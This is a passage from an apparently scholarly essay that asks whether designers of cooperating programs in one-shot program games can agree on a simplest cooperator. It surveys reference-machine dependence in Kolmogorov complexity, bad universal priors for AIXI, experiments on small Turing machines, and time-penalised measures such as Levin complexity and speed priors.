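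Renaming is also less natural for programs than for the states of a gas. Nobody reads CliqueBot's text as another way of writing FairBot_k, because the two programs do different things when run. A test could use this difference, as designers earlier used the payoffs to tell cooperation from defection. But we still can't tell which program is simpler from knowing what each one does.

### Size, physics and several measures at once

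The most obvious extra information is the machine's size, so one could choose the smallest universal machine as the reference. *Simplicity via Provability for Universal Prefix-free Turing Machines* (Calude, 2009) lists several small ones. Minsky's has 7 states and 4 symbols, one by Neary and Woods has 5 of each, and Rogozhin's has 4 states and 6 symbols. Minsky's has the fewest symbols and Rogozhin's has the fewest states, so which is smallest depends on what one counts. Shannon had already shown that two symbols are enough, given enough states. Even smaller machines are universal in a weaker sense, so the answer also depends on the definition of universal.

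Goertzel (2020), in *Grounding Occam's Razor in a Formal Theory of Simplicity*, describes the general problem as an infinite regress. Choosing the simplest reference machine requires a measure of the simplicity of machines, and that measure must also be chosen. Choosing by any other principle would stop the regress, but Goertzel argues that this principle would then matter at least as much as the preference for simplicity.

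Physics might provide such a principle. One could call a program simple if a physical system can represent it with little energy, so that the laws of physics replace the reference machine. Goertzel considers this reasonable for some purposes, but points out that the regress returns if physicists choose their theories for simplicity. Designers could avoid this by accepting current physics as given. They would still have to agree on which energy to count, since Goertzel mentions the energy needed to build a system, the energy needed to run it, and combinations of the two.

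Goertzel proposes using several measures of simplicity together and keeping the options that are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other option is at least as simple on every measure and simpler on one. With the two invented languages above as the measures, this method keeps only ε-grounded FairBot of the three cooperators, because neither of the others is shorter in either language. If we add Python as a third measure, CliqueBot also qualifies, because it is shorter than ε-grounded FairBot in Python. Designers who use different measures may therefore keep different programs.

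### Restricting the class of machines

*Complexity analysis for algorithmically simple strings* (Soklakov, 2002) starts from a difficulty that designers of cooperators also face. A constant error in complexity is harmless for long random strings, but with such an error we can't tell which of two simple hypotheses is simpler. Soklakov's example is Kepler's theory that planets move in ellipses. Astronomers found it simpler than the Copernican system of circles moving on circles, but on some universal machines the Copernican system has the shorter description. Soklakov suggests that people can agree on such cases because their brains are similar reference machines, and that the theory of Kolmogorov complexity should likewise consider only computers that are physically available.

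As an example of a restricted class, Soklakov takes a universal machine U and a finite set of short strings, and defines for each string s a machine with s built in. If U needs a program of n bits to output a string r together with s, the new machine can output r alone with a program of n bits minus the complexity of s, up to a constant. Machines with more built in therefore have shorter programs, and Soklakov compares this to more powerful computers requiring a more complex design.

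Soklakov's construction makes complexity easier to calculate. The complexity of a pair of strings normally equals the complexity of one plus the complexity of the other given the first, up to an error that can grow with the complexity of the strings. For the short strings in Soklakov's construction, the error is constant, so it doesn't affect which hypothesis has the lowest total. But the construction begins with a particular U and keeps it in the class. A designer who begins with V gets a class that includes V, and FairBot_k still has its one-bit code on V. People with similar brains might choose similar machines, but Soklakov's mathematics doesn't use this similarity.

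### Machines that are provably universal

Calude proposes counting a universal machine as simple if Peano arithmetic can prove from its full description that it is universal. This test doesn't depend on the machine's size. One machine that passes uses a list of all the machines that Peano arithmetic can prove to be prefix-free, and runs the ith machine on the list when its input begins with i zeros and a 1. Peano arithmetic can prove that this machine is universal.

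To show that Peano arithmetic cannot prove the universality of every universal machine, Calude combines a universal machine U with a function f that always returns a value. Given an input x, the new machine waits until f has produced more different values than x has bits, then runs U on x. If f takes infinitely many values, the wait always ends and the new machine is universal. Otherwise it halts on only finitely many inputs, so it is not universal. If Peano arithmetic could prove universality whenever it holds, an algorithm could search its proofs and list all the functions f that always return a value and take infinitely many values. No algorithm can produce that list, so there is at least one universal machine whose universality Peano arithmetic cannot prove.

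This test has a serious flaw as a way to choose a cooperator, because it depends on how a machine is described even when the description doesn't affect any complexity. If the new machine is universal, it gives the same output as U on every input, so all complexities are the same on both machines. Yet Peano arithmetic may be able to prove that U is universal but not that the new machine is.

Contrived machines also pass this test. If Peano arithmetic can prove that U is universal, it can also prove that V is, since V runs U after 1111. The same is true of the machines for all 24 orders of the four cooperators. A machine's halting probability is the chance that it halts when coin tosses supply its program. Calude reports that for every universal machine, there is one that passes the test and has exactly the same halting probability, so the test doesn't narrow the range of these probabilities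 either.

### A short interpreter on an accepted machine

In 2005, Hutter suggested a more practical test that accepts a machine if it has a short interpreter on a reference machine people already accept. The machine with a million random bits built in would fail. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, also consider requiring a short interpreter in the other direction. They conclude that the test only shifts the problem to choosing the already accepted machine.

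Designers would also have to agree on how short the interpreter must be. As calculated earlier, a machine can favour the one-line CliqueBot with an interpreter only a few hundred bits longer than necessary, so a limit that allows ordinary differences between languages would also allow that machine. If complexities on intuitively natural machines are roughly equal, any of these machines may do as the reference for estimating the complexity of a long text, but rough equality isn't enough for choosing between two CliqueBots whose complexities differ by a single bit.

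Leike and Hutter also construct reference machines with extreme effects on AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI considers every computable environment it could be in, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward, where rewards lie between 0 and 1. The choice of reference machine determines which environments count as simple.

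One of their constructions, the dogmatic prior, can make AIXI follow almost any fixed policy, such as doing nothing. It gives most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but permanently stops giving reward once the agent departs from it. Suppose this environment has 100 times the weight of the normal mixture of environments. Departing from the policy then has an expected reward of at most 1/101, so AIXI follows the policy whenever it expects a reward of more than 0.01 for doing so. Experience doesn't correct the belief, because the agent would see the same observations either way while it follows the policy. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, AIXI can get stuck with a policy that predicts only every third bit correctly, which is worse than guessing at random.

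Another construction, the indifference prior, applies when only the rewards in the first m steps count. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1. Every program on the new machine begins with m extra bits, one for each action, which determine whether the machine reverses that action before passing it to the original machine. All patterns of reversals have equal weight, so the original machine is equally likely to receive any sequence of actions, whatever the agent does. Every policy therefore has the same expected reward.

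Leike and Hutter calculate how long the interpreters for these machines must be. With the numbers used above, the dogmatic machine can imitate the original with a 7-bit interpreter. The interpreter in the other direction must describe the original machine, the policy and the threshold of 0.01, and this description is short if the policy is as simple as doing nothing. A machine with drastic effects can therefore pass the test in both directions. The indifference machine needs m bits to imitate the original, so the test excludes it when m is large.

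Prediction depends less on the choice of machine than action does. When a predictor based on algorithmic probability faces a computable sequence, its number of errors is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's complexity, so changing the machine raises this limit by only a constant. Leike and Hutter show that no such invariance theorem can hold for AIXI. A predictor sees the next bit even if it predicted wrongly, but an agent doesn't see what its other possible actions would have led to. An agent with the highest possible score by the standard of its own machine can score almost as low as possible by the standard of another.

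Adding deliberate exploration to AIXI can reduce the problem, because the agent then tries actions that its prior discourages. A designer in a one-shot game can't explore in this way, because the designer submits only one program and the game ends before the payoff can inform another choice.

### Convergence with more data

The usual reply to worries about the choice of reference machine is that the effects of that choice disappear with enough data. Neth (2022) explains this reply and its limits in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*. Solomonoff's method predicts the next bit of a sequence by comparing the algorithmic probabilities of its possible continuations. After ten zeros, we would expect another zero on a natural machine, because a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones. On what Neth calls a "gruesome" machine, the second program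 is shorter, and we would expect a one.

As the sequence gets longer, the predictions on any two universal machines almost surely converge. This follows from the invariance theorem. If one machine can simulate another using a 20-bit program, the first gives every sequence at least about a millionth of the probability that the second gives it. Since each machine can simulate the other, neither gives zero probability to a sequence that has positive probability on the other. The evidence may have to outweigh that factor of a million before the predictions agree. For ordinary programming languages, the simulating program is estimated to need at least 10,000 bits, so the factor could be 2 to the power of 10,000.

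Neth notes that long-run convergence doesn't settle short-run disagreements. In a one-shot program game, the designer has no observations to learn from, because the submitted program reads its opponent's source only after the designer has chosen it. A designer who predicts opponents with V assigns a probability of at least 1/2 to meeting FairBot_k, and one who uses the same codes in reverse order assigns at least that probability to meeting CliqueBot. If each submits the program they expect to meet, both programs defect and both players get 0.

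Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, makes a related point that the order of choice matters. If we fix two machines and then look at longer and longer parts of a sequence, the difference in complexity per bit shrinks to zero. But if we choose the machines after fixing the sequence, the difference between its complexities "can be literally anything". Designers are in the second position, because the texts they want to compare already exist when they look for a machine to measure them on.

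### Neth's dilemma

Another problem with Solomonoff's method is that no algorithm can compute its probabilities. The usual reply is that we can approximate them, for example by searching for short programs and stopping after a fixed time. Neth argues that this reply conflicts with the appeal to convergence, because computable approximations don't always converge.

The argument uses a construction by Hilary Putnam. For any computable prediction method, there is a sequence that begins with a 0 and then always continues with a bit to which the method gives a probability of at most 1/2. A computer can produce this sequence by running the method and doing the opposite of what it predicts. The method never does better on this sequence than random guessing, so it gives the infinite sequence a probability of zero. Every computable method therefore rules out some computable sequence, which Solomonoff's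 uncomputable method never does.

Two approximations can rule out different sequences, in which case they are not guaranteed to converge. A theorem by Nielsen and Stewart implies that at least one of them must then assign a positive probability to shared evidence driving them towards complete disagreement. We could accept only approximations that rule out the same sequences, but that would exclude some computable patterns in advance, and Solomonoff's method was supposed to avoid such assumptions. Neth therefore concludes that its supporters can appeal to convergence or to computable approximations, but not to both.

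One might object that a person could hold the uncomputable probabilities as their real beliefs and use approximations only to report them. Neth replies that a physical agent can probably represent and act on only computable probabilities.

The dilemma also applies when everyone uses the same machine, because people may approximate its probabilities differently. Designers of cooperators have a similar problem, since each has to stop searching for shorter programs at some point. One may stop at the 26-character CliqueBot and another at the 20-character version, even though both measure length in Python.

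### Shared knowledge

Two machines assign more similar complexities to a string if both can use the same background information. The conditional complexity K_U(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that makes U output x when U also receives the string y. Suppose y is a library of a billion bits that includes interpreters between the designers' languages. A program can then replace an interpreter of 10,000 bits or more with the interpreter's position in the library, which takes about 30 bits, and instructions for running it.

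This greatly reduces the emulation overhead, but instead of agreeing on a machine, the designers have to agree on the library y, down to the order of its contents. If CliqueBot's text is 1,000 bits from the beginning and FairBot_k's is near the end, specifying CliqueBot's position takes about 10 bits and specifying FairBot_k's takes about 30. Reordering the library could reverse this. Designers who know the same things but store them in different orders may therefore still choose different programs.

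The remaining translation overhead may also be too large. Even if it were only 30 bits in each direction, one program would have to be more than 60 bits simpler than another to guarantee the same order on both machines. Two versions of CliqueBot that differ by a space or by the order of their branches won't differ that much in complexity.

### What simplicity contributes to prediction

Sterkenburg doubts that simplicity is what makes Solomonoff's method work, so the method's success may not justify a preference for simplicity in general, including in the choice of a cooperator. The method's guarantees follow from universal dominance, Sterkenburg's term for giving some positive weight to every hypothesis in a very large class. If a hypothesis has a weight of 1/1,024, the method's total loss on any sequence exceeds that hypothesis's loss by at most 10 bits, when we measure loss by the logarithm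 of the probability given to each bit. This bound holds whether or not the hypothesis got its weight for being simple.

Sterkenburg also points out that the same predictors have other definitions, in which shorter programs don't necessarily get more weight. The usual definition feeds the machine fair coin tosses, but many other random sources give exactly the same class of predictors. Suppose the source produces a 1 nine times out of ten. A program of twenty 1s then has a probability of about 12 per cent, while a program of two 0s has a probability of 1 per cent. The longer program gets more weight, yet a suitable universal machine with this source makes the same predictions as some other machine with a fair coin.

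Dominance is of little use to designers, because a predictor can spread its weight over many hypotheses while a designer has to submit one program. A designer could choose that program at random according to the weights. For example, if four versions of CliqueBot have weights in the ratio 8 : 4 : 2 : 1 and both designers rank them in the same order, their choices match with probability 85/225 (38 per cent), and each expects a payoff of about 0.76. If their orders are opposite, the probability is 32/225 (14 per cent) and the expected payoff is about 0.28. If both always submitted their top version, each would get 2 in the first case and 0 in the second. Positive weights therefore ensure that the programs sometimes match, but full cooperation requires both designers to rank the same version first.

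Sterkenburg allows that someone may find a convincing argument for one natural machine. The argument would have to come from outside the theory, because the theory's guarantees apply equally to all universal machines. Sterkenburg suspects that it would amount to an argument for a particular inductive bias, a prior assumption about which patterns to expect. Similarly, a designer who argued that the reference machine should have text comparison as a basic operation would be arguing for CliqueBot, and one who argued for proof search would be arguing for FairBot_k.

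## Whether small machines agree on what is simple

No mathematical test has singled out a natural reference machine, but ordinary machines might still rank strings similarly by simplicity in practice. Very small machines don't have room to store FairBot_k's text. Researchers have run the small machines of several kinds and checked whether the same strings are simple on each kind. Their results are the best evidence for a ranking by simplicity that doesn't depend on the language.

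### Frequency as a measure of simplicity

These experiments rely on Levin's coding theorem, by which the prefix complexity of a string equals minus the base-2 logarithm of its algorithmic probability, up to a constant. Roughly, a string that makes up one output in 1,024 has a complexity of 10 bits. Nobody can compute the exact probability, but one can run every machine of some small size and count how often each string appears.

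The method first appeared in *On the Kolmogorov-Chaitin Complexity for short sequences* (2007). In *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008), Delahaye and Zenil used it to compare the 4,096 Turing machines that have two states and two symbols with the 256 elementary cellular automata. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1 and change according to their own value and those of their two neighbours. They ran each machine twice, once on a background of 0s and once on a background of 1s.

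Delahaye and Zenil group each string with its mirror image and with the string made by swapping its 0s and 1s, since a short fixed program can turn one into the other. The eight three-bit strings then form three groups. The Turing machines produced 000 or 111 about 87 per cent of the time, 010 or 101 about 9 per cent, and the other four strings the rest of the time. The cellular automata produced the three groups in the same order of frequency.

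To measure agreement on longer strings, Delahaye and Zenil used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.94 for strings of four bits, fell to 0.44 at six bits and rose to 0.80 at twelve. They conjecture that both kinds of machine approach the same order as the experiments grow, and propose calling a model of computation natural if it preserves that order. If they are right, designers could use the common order without choosing a single machine. Counting each machine on a finite list once also avoids the difficulty that Müller found with weighting all universal machines, although the result depends on the list.

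The correlations for longer strings, however, cover very few of those strings. The 4,096 strings of twelve bits form 1,056 groups, and the correlation of 0.80 is based on only 11 of them. The lowest correlation, at six bits, is based on the most groups, 15 out of 20.

### Larger runs and other kinds of machine

In *On the Algorithmic Nature of the World*, Zenil and Delahaye (2009) added a third kind of machine, the Post tag system, which repeatedly removes symbols from the front of a string and appends others that depend on what it removed. They used 2,000 tag systems, 2,000 Turing machines with three states and 2,000 cellular automata with a slightly larger neighbourhood. This time they ranked each string separately instead of grouping strings, and the rank correlations were much lower.

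| Length of strings | Turing machines and cellular automata | Turing machines and tag systems | Cellular automata and tag systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 5 bits | 0.24 or 0.30 | 0.07 or 0.18 | 0.18 or 0.02 |
| 6 bits | 0 | 0 | 0.23 |
| 7 bits | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0 |

The published table for five bits gives two values for each pair, so these figures need some caution. Part of the drop may also come from the lack of grouping, because two machines that swap 0000 and 1111 count as disagreeing without it. Even so, it is hard to see a common order in these numbers.

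The largest run used Turing machines alone. Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues (2012), in *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines*, covered all 26.6 trillion machines with five states and two symbols, using symmetries to avoid running most of them. They stopped each machine after 500 steps, and the calculation took 18 days on 25 processors. It produced 99,608 different strings, including every string shorter than twelve bits.

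The resulting order looks sensible. Among seven-bit strings, 0000000 and 1111111 are the simplest, and irregular strings such as 0001011 come last. But the differences can be tiny. Based on the published frequencies, 10111101 has a complexity of 20.8 bits and 10111011 has a complexity of 21.0 bits.

The rank correlation between the four-state and five-state machines was 0.93 over the 1,832 strings that the four-state machines produce. But this compares machines of the same kind, since every four-state machine is also a five-state machine that never uses its fifth state. Some pairs of strings still changed order, such as 000100 and 101001.

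Zenil, Badillo and colleagues (2017), in *Coding-theorem Like Behaviour and Emergence of the Universal Distribution*, compared five-state Turing machines with weaker models, including 40,000 grammars and simple devices that translate one string into another. The more powerful the model, the better its ranking agreed with that of the Turing machines. Zenil and colleagues take this as a sign that arbitrary choices matter less than one might expect. However, the closest model was a set of four-state Turing machines stopped early, so this agreement is again between machines of the same kind. Models that never halt agreed less well.

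### The effect of length

The best test so far uses IMP2, a programming language with assignments, loops, conditions and arithmetic. Leyva-Acosta, Acuña Yeomans and Hernandez-Quiroz (2024), in *An additively optimal interpreter for approximating Kolmogorov prefix complexity*, designed it so that they could prove the invariance theorem for it, rather than for this test. They ran all 2.2 trillion programs of up to 40 bits, which produced 145 strings, including every string of up to six bits.

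The rank correlation between IMP2 and the Turing machines was 0.85 over all strings of up to six bits, but 0 among strings of any one length from three to six bits. The overall correlation arises only because both rank short strings as simpler than long ones.

We can check that length explains the whole figure. There are 126 strings of one to six bits. Suppose two rankings both put shorter strings first but order the strings of each length at random. Their expected correlation is

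1 − Σ(n³ − n) / (126³ − 126) = 0.85,

where n runs over the numbers of strings of each length: 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. A shared preference for short strings may also account for much of the 0.93 between the four-state and five-state machines.

IMP2 orders strings differently because of how it writes its output. A program leaves numbers in memory, and IMP2 converts each number to the string at that position in a list: 1 becomes 0, 2 becomes 1, 3 becomes 00, and so on. The string 000 is number 7 and 111 is number 14. Small numbers are easier to produce, so the frequencies of the strings closely follow their order in the list. Turing machines that run once on a tape of 0s and once on a tape of 1s produce 000 and 111 equally often.

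Using frequency in place of program length doesn't explain the disagreement, because within IMP2 a string's frequency and the length of the shortest program found for it had a rank correlation of about 0.92 at each length. Leyva-Acosta and colleagues suggest that IMP2 may need many more programs before it converges, or that it may be less natural than the other models. The second suggestion shows a weakness in defining naturalness by agreement. If a reasonable language counts as unnatural whenever it disagrees with the others, no experiment can show that natural languages disagree.

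### Minsky's argument from sparseness

Minsky (1985) had a different reason to expect agreement. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, he argues that we could talk to aliens about arithmetic because any mind that searches through simple processes will find the same ones. His sparseness principle holds that when relatively simple processes produce two similar things, the two "will tend to be identical". There are few small sets of rules, and each has many consequences, so usually no small set of rules produces a slightly different set of consequences.

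The evidence comes from Minsky and a student, Daniel Bobrow, who wrote down Turing machines one after another and looked at what the first few thousand did. Some stopped, many erased their input, and most of the others soon repeated the same steps forever. The few that did anything interesting all repeatedly made a string of symbols one longer. Minsky calls these A-machines. B-machines, which count in a similar but not identical way, would appear only much later in the list, so a searcher would find many A-machines first. Minsky also says that as a child he tried to invent a number system with three signs instead of two, and always ended up with wrong arithmetic or no signs at all.

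Minsky himself calls these arguments "very weak", but they fit the problem of separate designers better than the frequency experiments do. The designers only need their searches to reach the same cooperator first, even if they disagree about the complexity of other strings.

FairBot is the unique cooperator in provability logic only when nested proofs are excluded. One extra symbol gives a rival, □□p, so the uniqueness result doesn't show that cooperators are sparse.

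CliqueBot fits the principle badly. A-machines behave identically even though their rules may differ, but two CliqueBots cooperate with each other only if their text is identical, so swapping the branches in one of them is enough to prevent cooperation. FairBot_k and its transpose can also be equally long, although they act in opposite ways. Similar cooperating programs are therefore often equally simple without being identical.

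### Conventions that the experiments share

Even the number of machines of a given size depends on how one defines a Turing machine. A machine with three states and two symbols needs six instructions. In Zenil and Delahaye's version, each instruction chooses one of two symbols, two directions and three next states, which gives 12⁶ = 2,985,984 machines. Soler-Toscano and colleagues add the option to halt without moving, which raises the choices per instruction from 12 to 14 and gives 14⁶ = 7,529,536 machines. *Reconstruction of Geometric and Structural Aspects of Undeciphered Messages by Information-theoretic Methods* (2026), which applies the method to the Phaistos Disc, an undeciphered clay disc from Crete, counts 16⁶ = 16,777,216. That is the total if halting is a fourth state and the head still moves.

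The choice of definition also affects the frequencies. One machine in seven halts at its first step under the second definition, compared with one in four under the third, so more of the outputs are very short under the third.

The symbols on the blank tape also affect which strings are common. A Turing machine that changes nothing leaves 0s on a tape of 0s, which helps to make 000 common. On a tape that alternated between 0 and 1, the same machine would leave 010 or 101.

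Steve Gardner asked on the mailing list Foundations of Mathematics whether the number of states times the number of symbols is the accepted measure of a Turing machine's complexity, whatever the formalism. Pratt (2008) answered that it isn't, and gave the extreme example of a machine that moves around a blank quarter of the plane and never writes. The machine can detect the two edges, so its distances from them work as two counters that it can raise, lower and test for zero. A machine with two counters can be universal. But if we count only the symbols this machine can write, the product is 0, however many states it has. In the same thread, Zenil-Chavez (2008), in *Complexity of (Universal) Turing Machines*, recommended the paper by Delahaye and Zenil.

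Pratt's other example is a machine with two states and three symbols. Stephen Wolfram had offered a prize for settling whether it is universal. The usual definition of universality fixes in advance how to encode the simulated machine and leaves all but a finite part of the tape blank. The prize rules allowed any suitable encoding and a repeating pattern along the whole tape. Alex Smith's proof needed a non-repeating pattern, which a machine with one counter could write. Pratt objected that supplying a counter can itself make a machine universal, for example if the machine already has one counter. Whether a machine this small counts as universal thus depends on how much computation may go into preparing its tape.

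Pratt also criticized Delahaye and Zenil's paper for dealing only with pathological differences between languages, not those that arise naturally between existing ones. The later result for IMP2 supports this criticism, because nobody designed that language to disagree with Turing machines.

### From short strings to cooperators

The experiments cover strings much shorter than any cooperator's text. Twelve bits are one and a half characters, while the 20-character CliqueBot has 160 bits. The longest string produced by the five-state machines has 49 bits. *Tighter Bounds for Algorithmic Complexity Estimation* (2026) notes that the existing tables are mostly based on five-state machines and that larger sets require sampling. Six-state machines are about 3,600 times as numerous as five-state ones, so running them all at the 2012 speed would take about 177 years. The number of machines first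 reaches the number of 160-bit texts at 14 states.

A bigger difference is that these machines start on a blank tape and only print, while a cooperator has to read its opponent's program and respond to it. Even comparing two texts needs a fairly large Turing machine. The one described earlier has eight states and five symbols, and there are about 10⁸⁰ machines of that size.

IMP2 can read input, but its programs of up to 40 bits are also too small to compare two texts, which requires a loop. Leyva-Acosta and colleagues give a five-line program that computes 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. Judging by its place in their list, the program takes about 600 bits, and its loop alone takes 147.

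### Searching for the first cooperator

A direct test would list the programs of several small languages in order of length and record the first conditional cooperator in each. Nobody appears to have published such a search. Duclaux and colleagues computed equilibria among eight programs, but they chose the programs by hand. The forum post *Modal SAT* describes the problem of deciding whether, given two lists of modal agents, some agent defects against those on one list and gets those on the other to cooperate with it. That problem involves only one language and concerns whether such an agent exists, not how long it is.

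We can do a very small version by hand in the invented languages A and B. The only complete programs shorter than three tokens are `C` and `D`. With three tokens, a program must have the form `run x y`, where x and y are each `opp`, `self`, `C` or `D`, so there are 16 to check. If x is `C` or `D`, the program always takes the same action. If x is `self`, it runs itself forever. That leaves four:

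| Program | Against its own copy | Against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|
| `run opp C` | cooperates | defects |
| `run opp D` | defects | defects |
| `run opp opp` | never halts | defects |
| `run opp self` | never halts | defects |

The first conditional cooperator in both languages is therefore `run opp C`, or TitForTatBot. The languages agree here, as designers hope they will, because A and B share every token in the program. The agreement disappears if the designers require a program that no opponent can exploit. The shortest candidates found so far are then CliqueBot in A and FairBot in B.

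A serious version would need languages designed for other purposes that differ in their basic operations. The researchers would have to fix the required properties in advance. They would also have to test each program against a set of opponents, because no algorithm can check every property in general. They would need a limit on running time too, which would exclude a FairBot_k that tries every text of up to k characters, so they could find FairBot_k only in a language with a faster prover. They could then translate the winning programs into one language and play them against each other to see whether designers who used different languages would cooperate.

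If the same design came first in languages with different basic operations, that would be good evidence for a common order. If CliqueBot came first wherever the language could compare texts in one step, and FairBot_k wherever it could search for proofs in one step, the order would depend on each language's basic operations. The search would be practical only in languages where cooperators are very short. The IMP2 run took 52 hours for programs of up to 40 bits. The number of programs doubles with each extra bit, so the same computer would need about 6,000 years to reach 60 bits.

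## Charging programs for running time

Plain program length doesn't measure how long a program takes to run. FairBot_k is short in a suitable language, but if it has to try every possible proof, a player may never see its answer. Some measures of complexity count running time as well as length. Under some of these measures, FairBot_k is more complex than CliqueBot on any two machines chosen in advance, as long as k is large enough.

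### Levin complexity and universal search

Levin complexity, written Kt, adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program:

Kt_U(x) = min { |p| + log₂ t : U(p) outputs x within t steps }.

Suppose a 100-bit program prints some text after 2⁶⁰ steps, and a 150-bit program prints it after 2⁸ steps. Adding the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps to each program's length gives totals of 160 and 158 bits. If no other program that prints the text has a lower total, the text has a Kt of 158. Its plain complexity is at most 100.

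The two measures can be much further apart. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (Lu and Oliveira, 2022) gives an example with prime numbers. A short program can find the smallest prime with n binary digits by trying one number after another, so the plain complexity of that prime is at most about log n plus a constant. But the fastest deterministic method the paper reports for producing an n-digit prime, smallest or not, takes about 2^(n/2) steps. For a prime of 1,000 binary digits, this gives an upper bound on Kt of a little over 500 bits.

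The logarithm in the definition comes from universal search, which Levin published in 1973. The method applies to any problem whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding a factor of a large number. The search runs in phases. In phase i, it runs every program p of at most i bits for 2^(i − |p|) steps and checks their outputs. A program that needs t steps therefore finishes in the first phase whose number is at least |p| + log₂ t. An extra bit of length and a doubling of the running time each delay a solution by one phase, which is why each adds one to Kt.

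In *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, which first appeared in 1984, Levin (2026) states that searching in order of Kt is as fast as any other method, up to a constant factor. The factor can be enormous, because each extra bit halves a program's share of the time. In *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) calculate that phase i of the search takes i × 2ⁱ steps. A 20-bit program that needs 1,024 steps finishes in phase 30, by the end of which the search has taken about 62 billion steps. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) identifies the constant factor as the main obstacle to using the method in practice.

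Unlike plain complexity, Kt is computable. Hutter's short guide *Algorithmic information theory* explains that Kt is essentially the logarithm of the time universal search takes to find x. One can therefore calculate Kt by running the search until some program prints x and noting the phase in which it does so. Designers who agreed on a machine could in principle calculate the Kt of any text.

### Speed priors

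Algorithmic probability gives a program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, however slow it is. Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, proposed an alternative that also gives less weight to slow programs. It uses the phases of universal search:

S_Fast(x) = Σᵢ 2⁻ⁱ Σₚ 2^(−|p|),

where i runs over all phases and p runs over the programs that print x in phase i. A program first prints x in a phase numbered roughly |p| + log₂ t, and it does so again in every later phase. The later phases together add as much as the first one. Filan and colleagues use this to show that, up to a constant factor,

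S_Fast(x) = Σₚ 2^(−2|p|) / t(p, x),

where p now runs over all programs that print x, and t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes. They also define a variant that follows Kt more directly:

S_Kt(x) = Σₚ 2^(−|p|) / t(p, x).

The two formulas differ in how large a speedup offsets one extra bit of length. Suppose one program has 20 bits and prints x in 2²⁰ steps, and another has 30 bits and prints it in 2⁸ steps. In S_Kt their weights are 2⁻⁴⁰ and 2⁻³⁸, so the faster program counts four times as much. In S_Fast their weights are 2⁻⁶⁰ and 2⁻⁶⁸, so the shorter program counts 256 times as much. Designers who agreed on a machine and on penalizing running time could still rank two programs differently.

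The choice between them matters less for prediction. Filan and colleagues prove that a predictor based on either prior makes at most on the order of log n errors in the first n bits of any sequence that some program can produce in polynomial time. Both priors are computable, but no polynomial-time method can approximate either. If one could, Putnam's construction, described earlier, would produce in polynomial time a sequence on which the predictor gets every bit wrong, which contradicts the error bound.

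### How far the time charge depends on the machine

If U, using an interpreter v, takes at most s steps to imitate each step of V, the proof of the invariance theorem also gives

Kt_U(x) ≤ Kt_V(x) + |v| + log₂ s.

A slowdown by a factor of 1,000 therefore adds about 10 bits. Some imitations get slower the longer they run. Lu and Oliveira use a universal machine that takes up to c × t × log t steps to imitate t steps of another machine. This adds up to log c + log log t bits. When t is 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, log log t is about 5 bits, and squaring t adds one more. Levin removes the log log t term by using storage modification machines, whose memory is a network of cells that a program can relink.

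Filan and colleagues assume only that the slowdown is polynomial. If U needed t² steps to imitate t steps of V, the time charge would double, from 40 bits to 80 when t is 2⁴⁰. As t grew, the difference between the two machines' time charges would exceed any constant.

Even with a small slowdown, the interpreter's length still counts. For ordinary languages the estimate was at least 10,000 bits, far more than the slowdown adds. Charging for time doesn't rule out contrived machines either. The machine V constructed earlier gives FairBot_k's text a one-bit code and CliqueBot's text a four-bit code. Printing a text takes about one step per bit, so if FairBot_k's text had a million bits, printing it would add about 20 bits, while printing CliqueBot's 208 bits would add about 8. CliqueBot would have the lower total, 12 bits to 21. But someone who wanted FairBot_k to have the lower total could make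 CliqueBot's code 10 bits longer, which would raise CliqueBot's total to 22.

Dewey (2014), in *Additively efficient universal computers*, argues that the laws of physics may allow running times to differ much less between machines. An interpreter slows down every step. A universal constructor, a machine that can build any other machine, could instead build a copy of V and hand it the input, and the computation would then run at V's own speed. The total would be at most t + c steps, where c is the number of steps needed to build V and doesn't depend on the input. Dewey credits the idea to David Deutsch and proves that it works if a computation takes no more time than the sum of its parts and the constructor can set the input aside in a time that doesn't grow with the input.

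Dewey demonstrates this on a Turing machine with 28 states and 5 symbols, an extension of Minsky's small universal machine. A five-symbol constructor writes another program on the tape, and the machine then erases the constructor and starts the new program. For physical computers, Dewey argues informally that people are biological machines and already use machines to build most other machines. Dewey therefore finds it plausible that a general-purpose molecular-scale factory could build any computer humans could ever build.

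If so, the machine would hardly affect the time charge for long computations. Suppose building V takes a billion steps. For a computation of 2⁶⁰ steps, the charge rises by about a billionth of a bit, but for a cooperator that takes only 1,000 steps, it rises from 10 bits to 30. Dewey adds that no present-day computer is flexible enough to work this way, and expects the speeds of computers to keep differing by polynomial factors for some time.

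A constructor also needs a description of the machine it will build, which lengthens the program just as an interpreter does. On Dewey's Turing machine, writing the three symbols xAy takes a codeword of 11 symbols. Dewey's argument therefore makes running time less dependent on the choice of machine, but not program length.

### Whose run to time

Kt charges for the time it takes to produce an object. If the object is the text of a cooperator, the charge covers only printing the text, which is quick even for FairBot_k. To take account of the proof search, designers have to time the cooperator while it plays. They could charge a program p for its length plus the logarithm of the time it takes against an opponent q:

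|p| + log₂ t(p, q).

They then have to choose q. They could time each program against its own copy, take the slowest run over a list of opponents, or take an average.

Charging for running time is harder when programs use randomness, because their running time varies even against the same opponent. The same difficulty arises in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015), which adapts universal search from printing strings to finding policies for tasks that involve chance. Lu and Oliveira describe two rules for limiting the time of programs that print a string with probability at least 2/3. One applies the limit to every possible run. The other requires only that the program print the string within the limit with probability at least 2/3. Although they find that the choice doesn't matter for their results, it does matter for ε-grounded FairBot.

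### Timing the three cooperators

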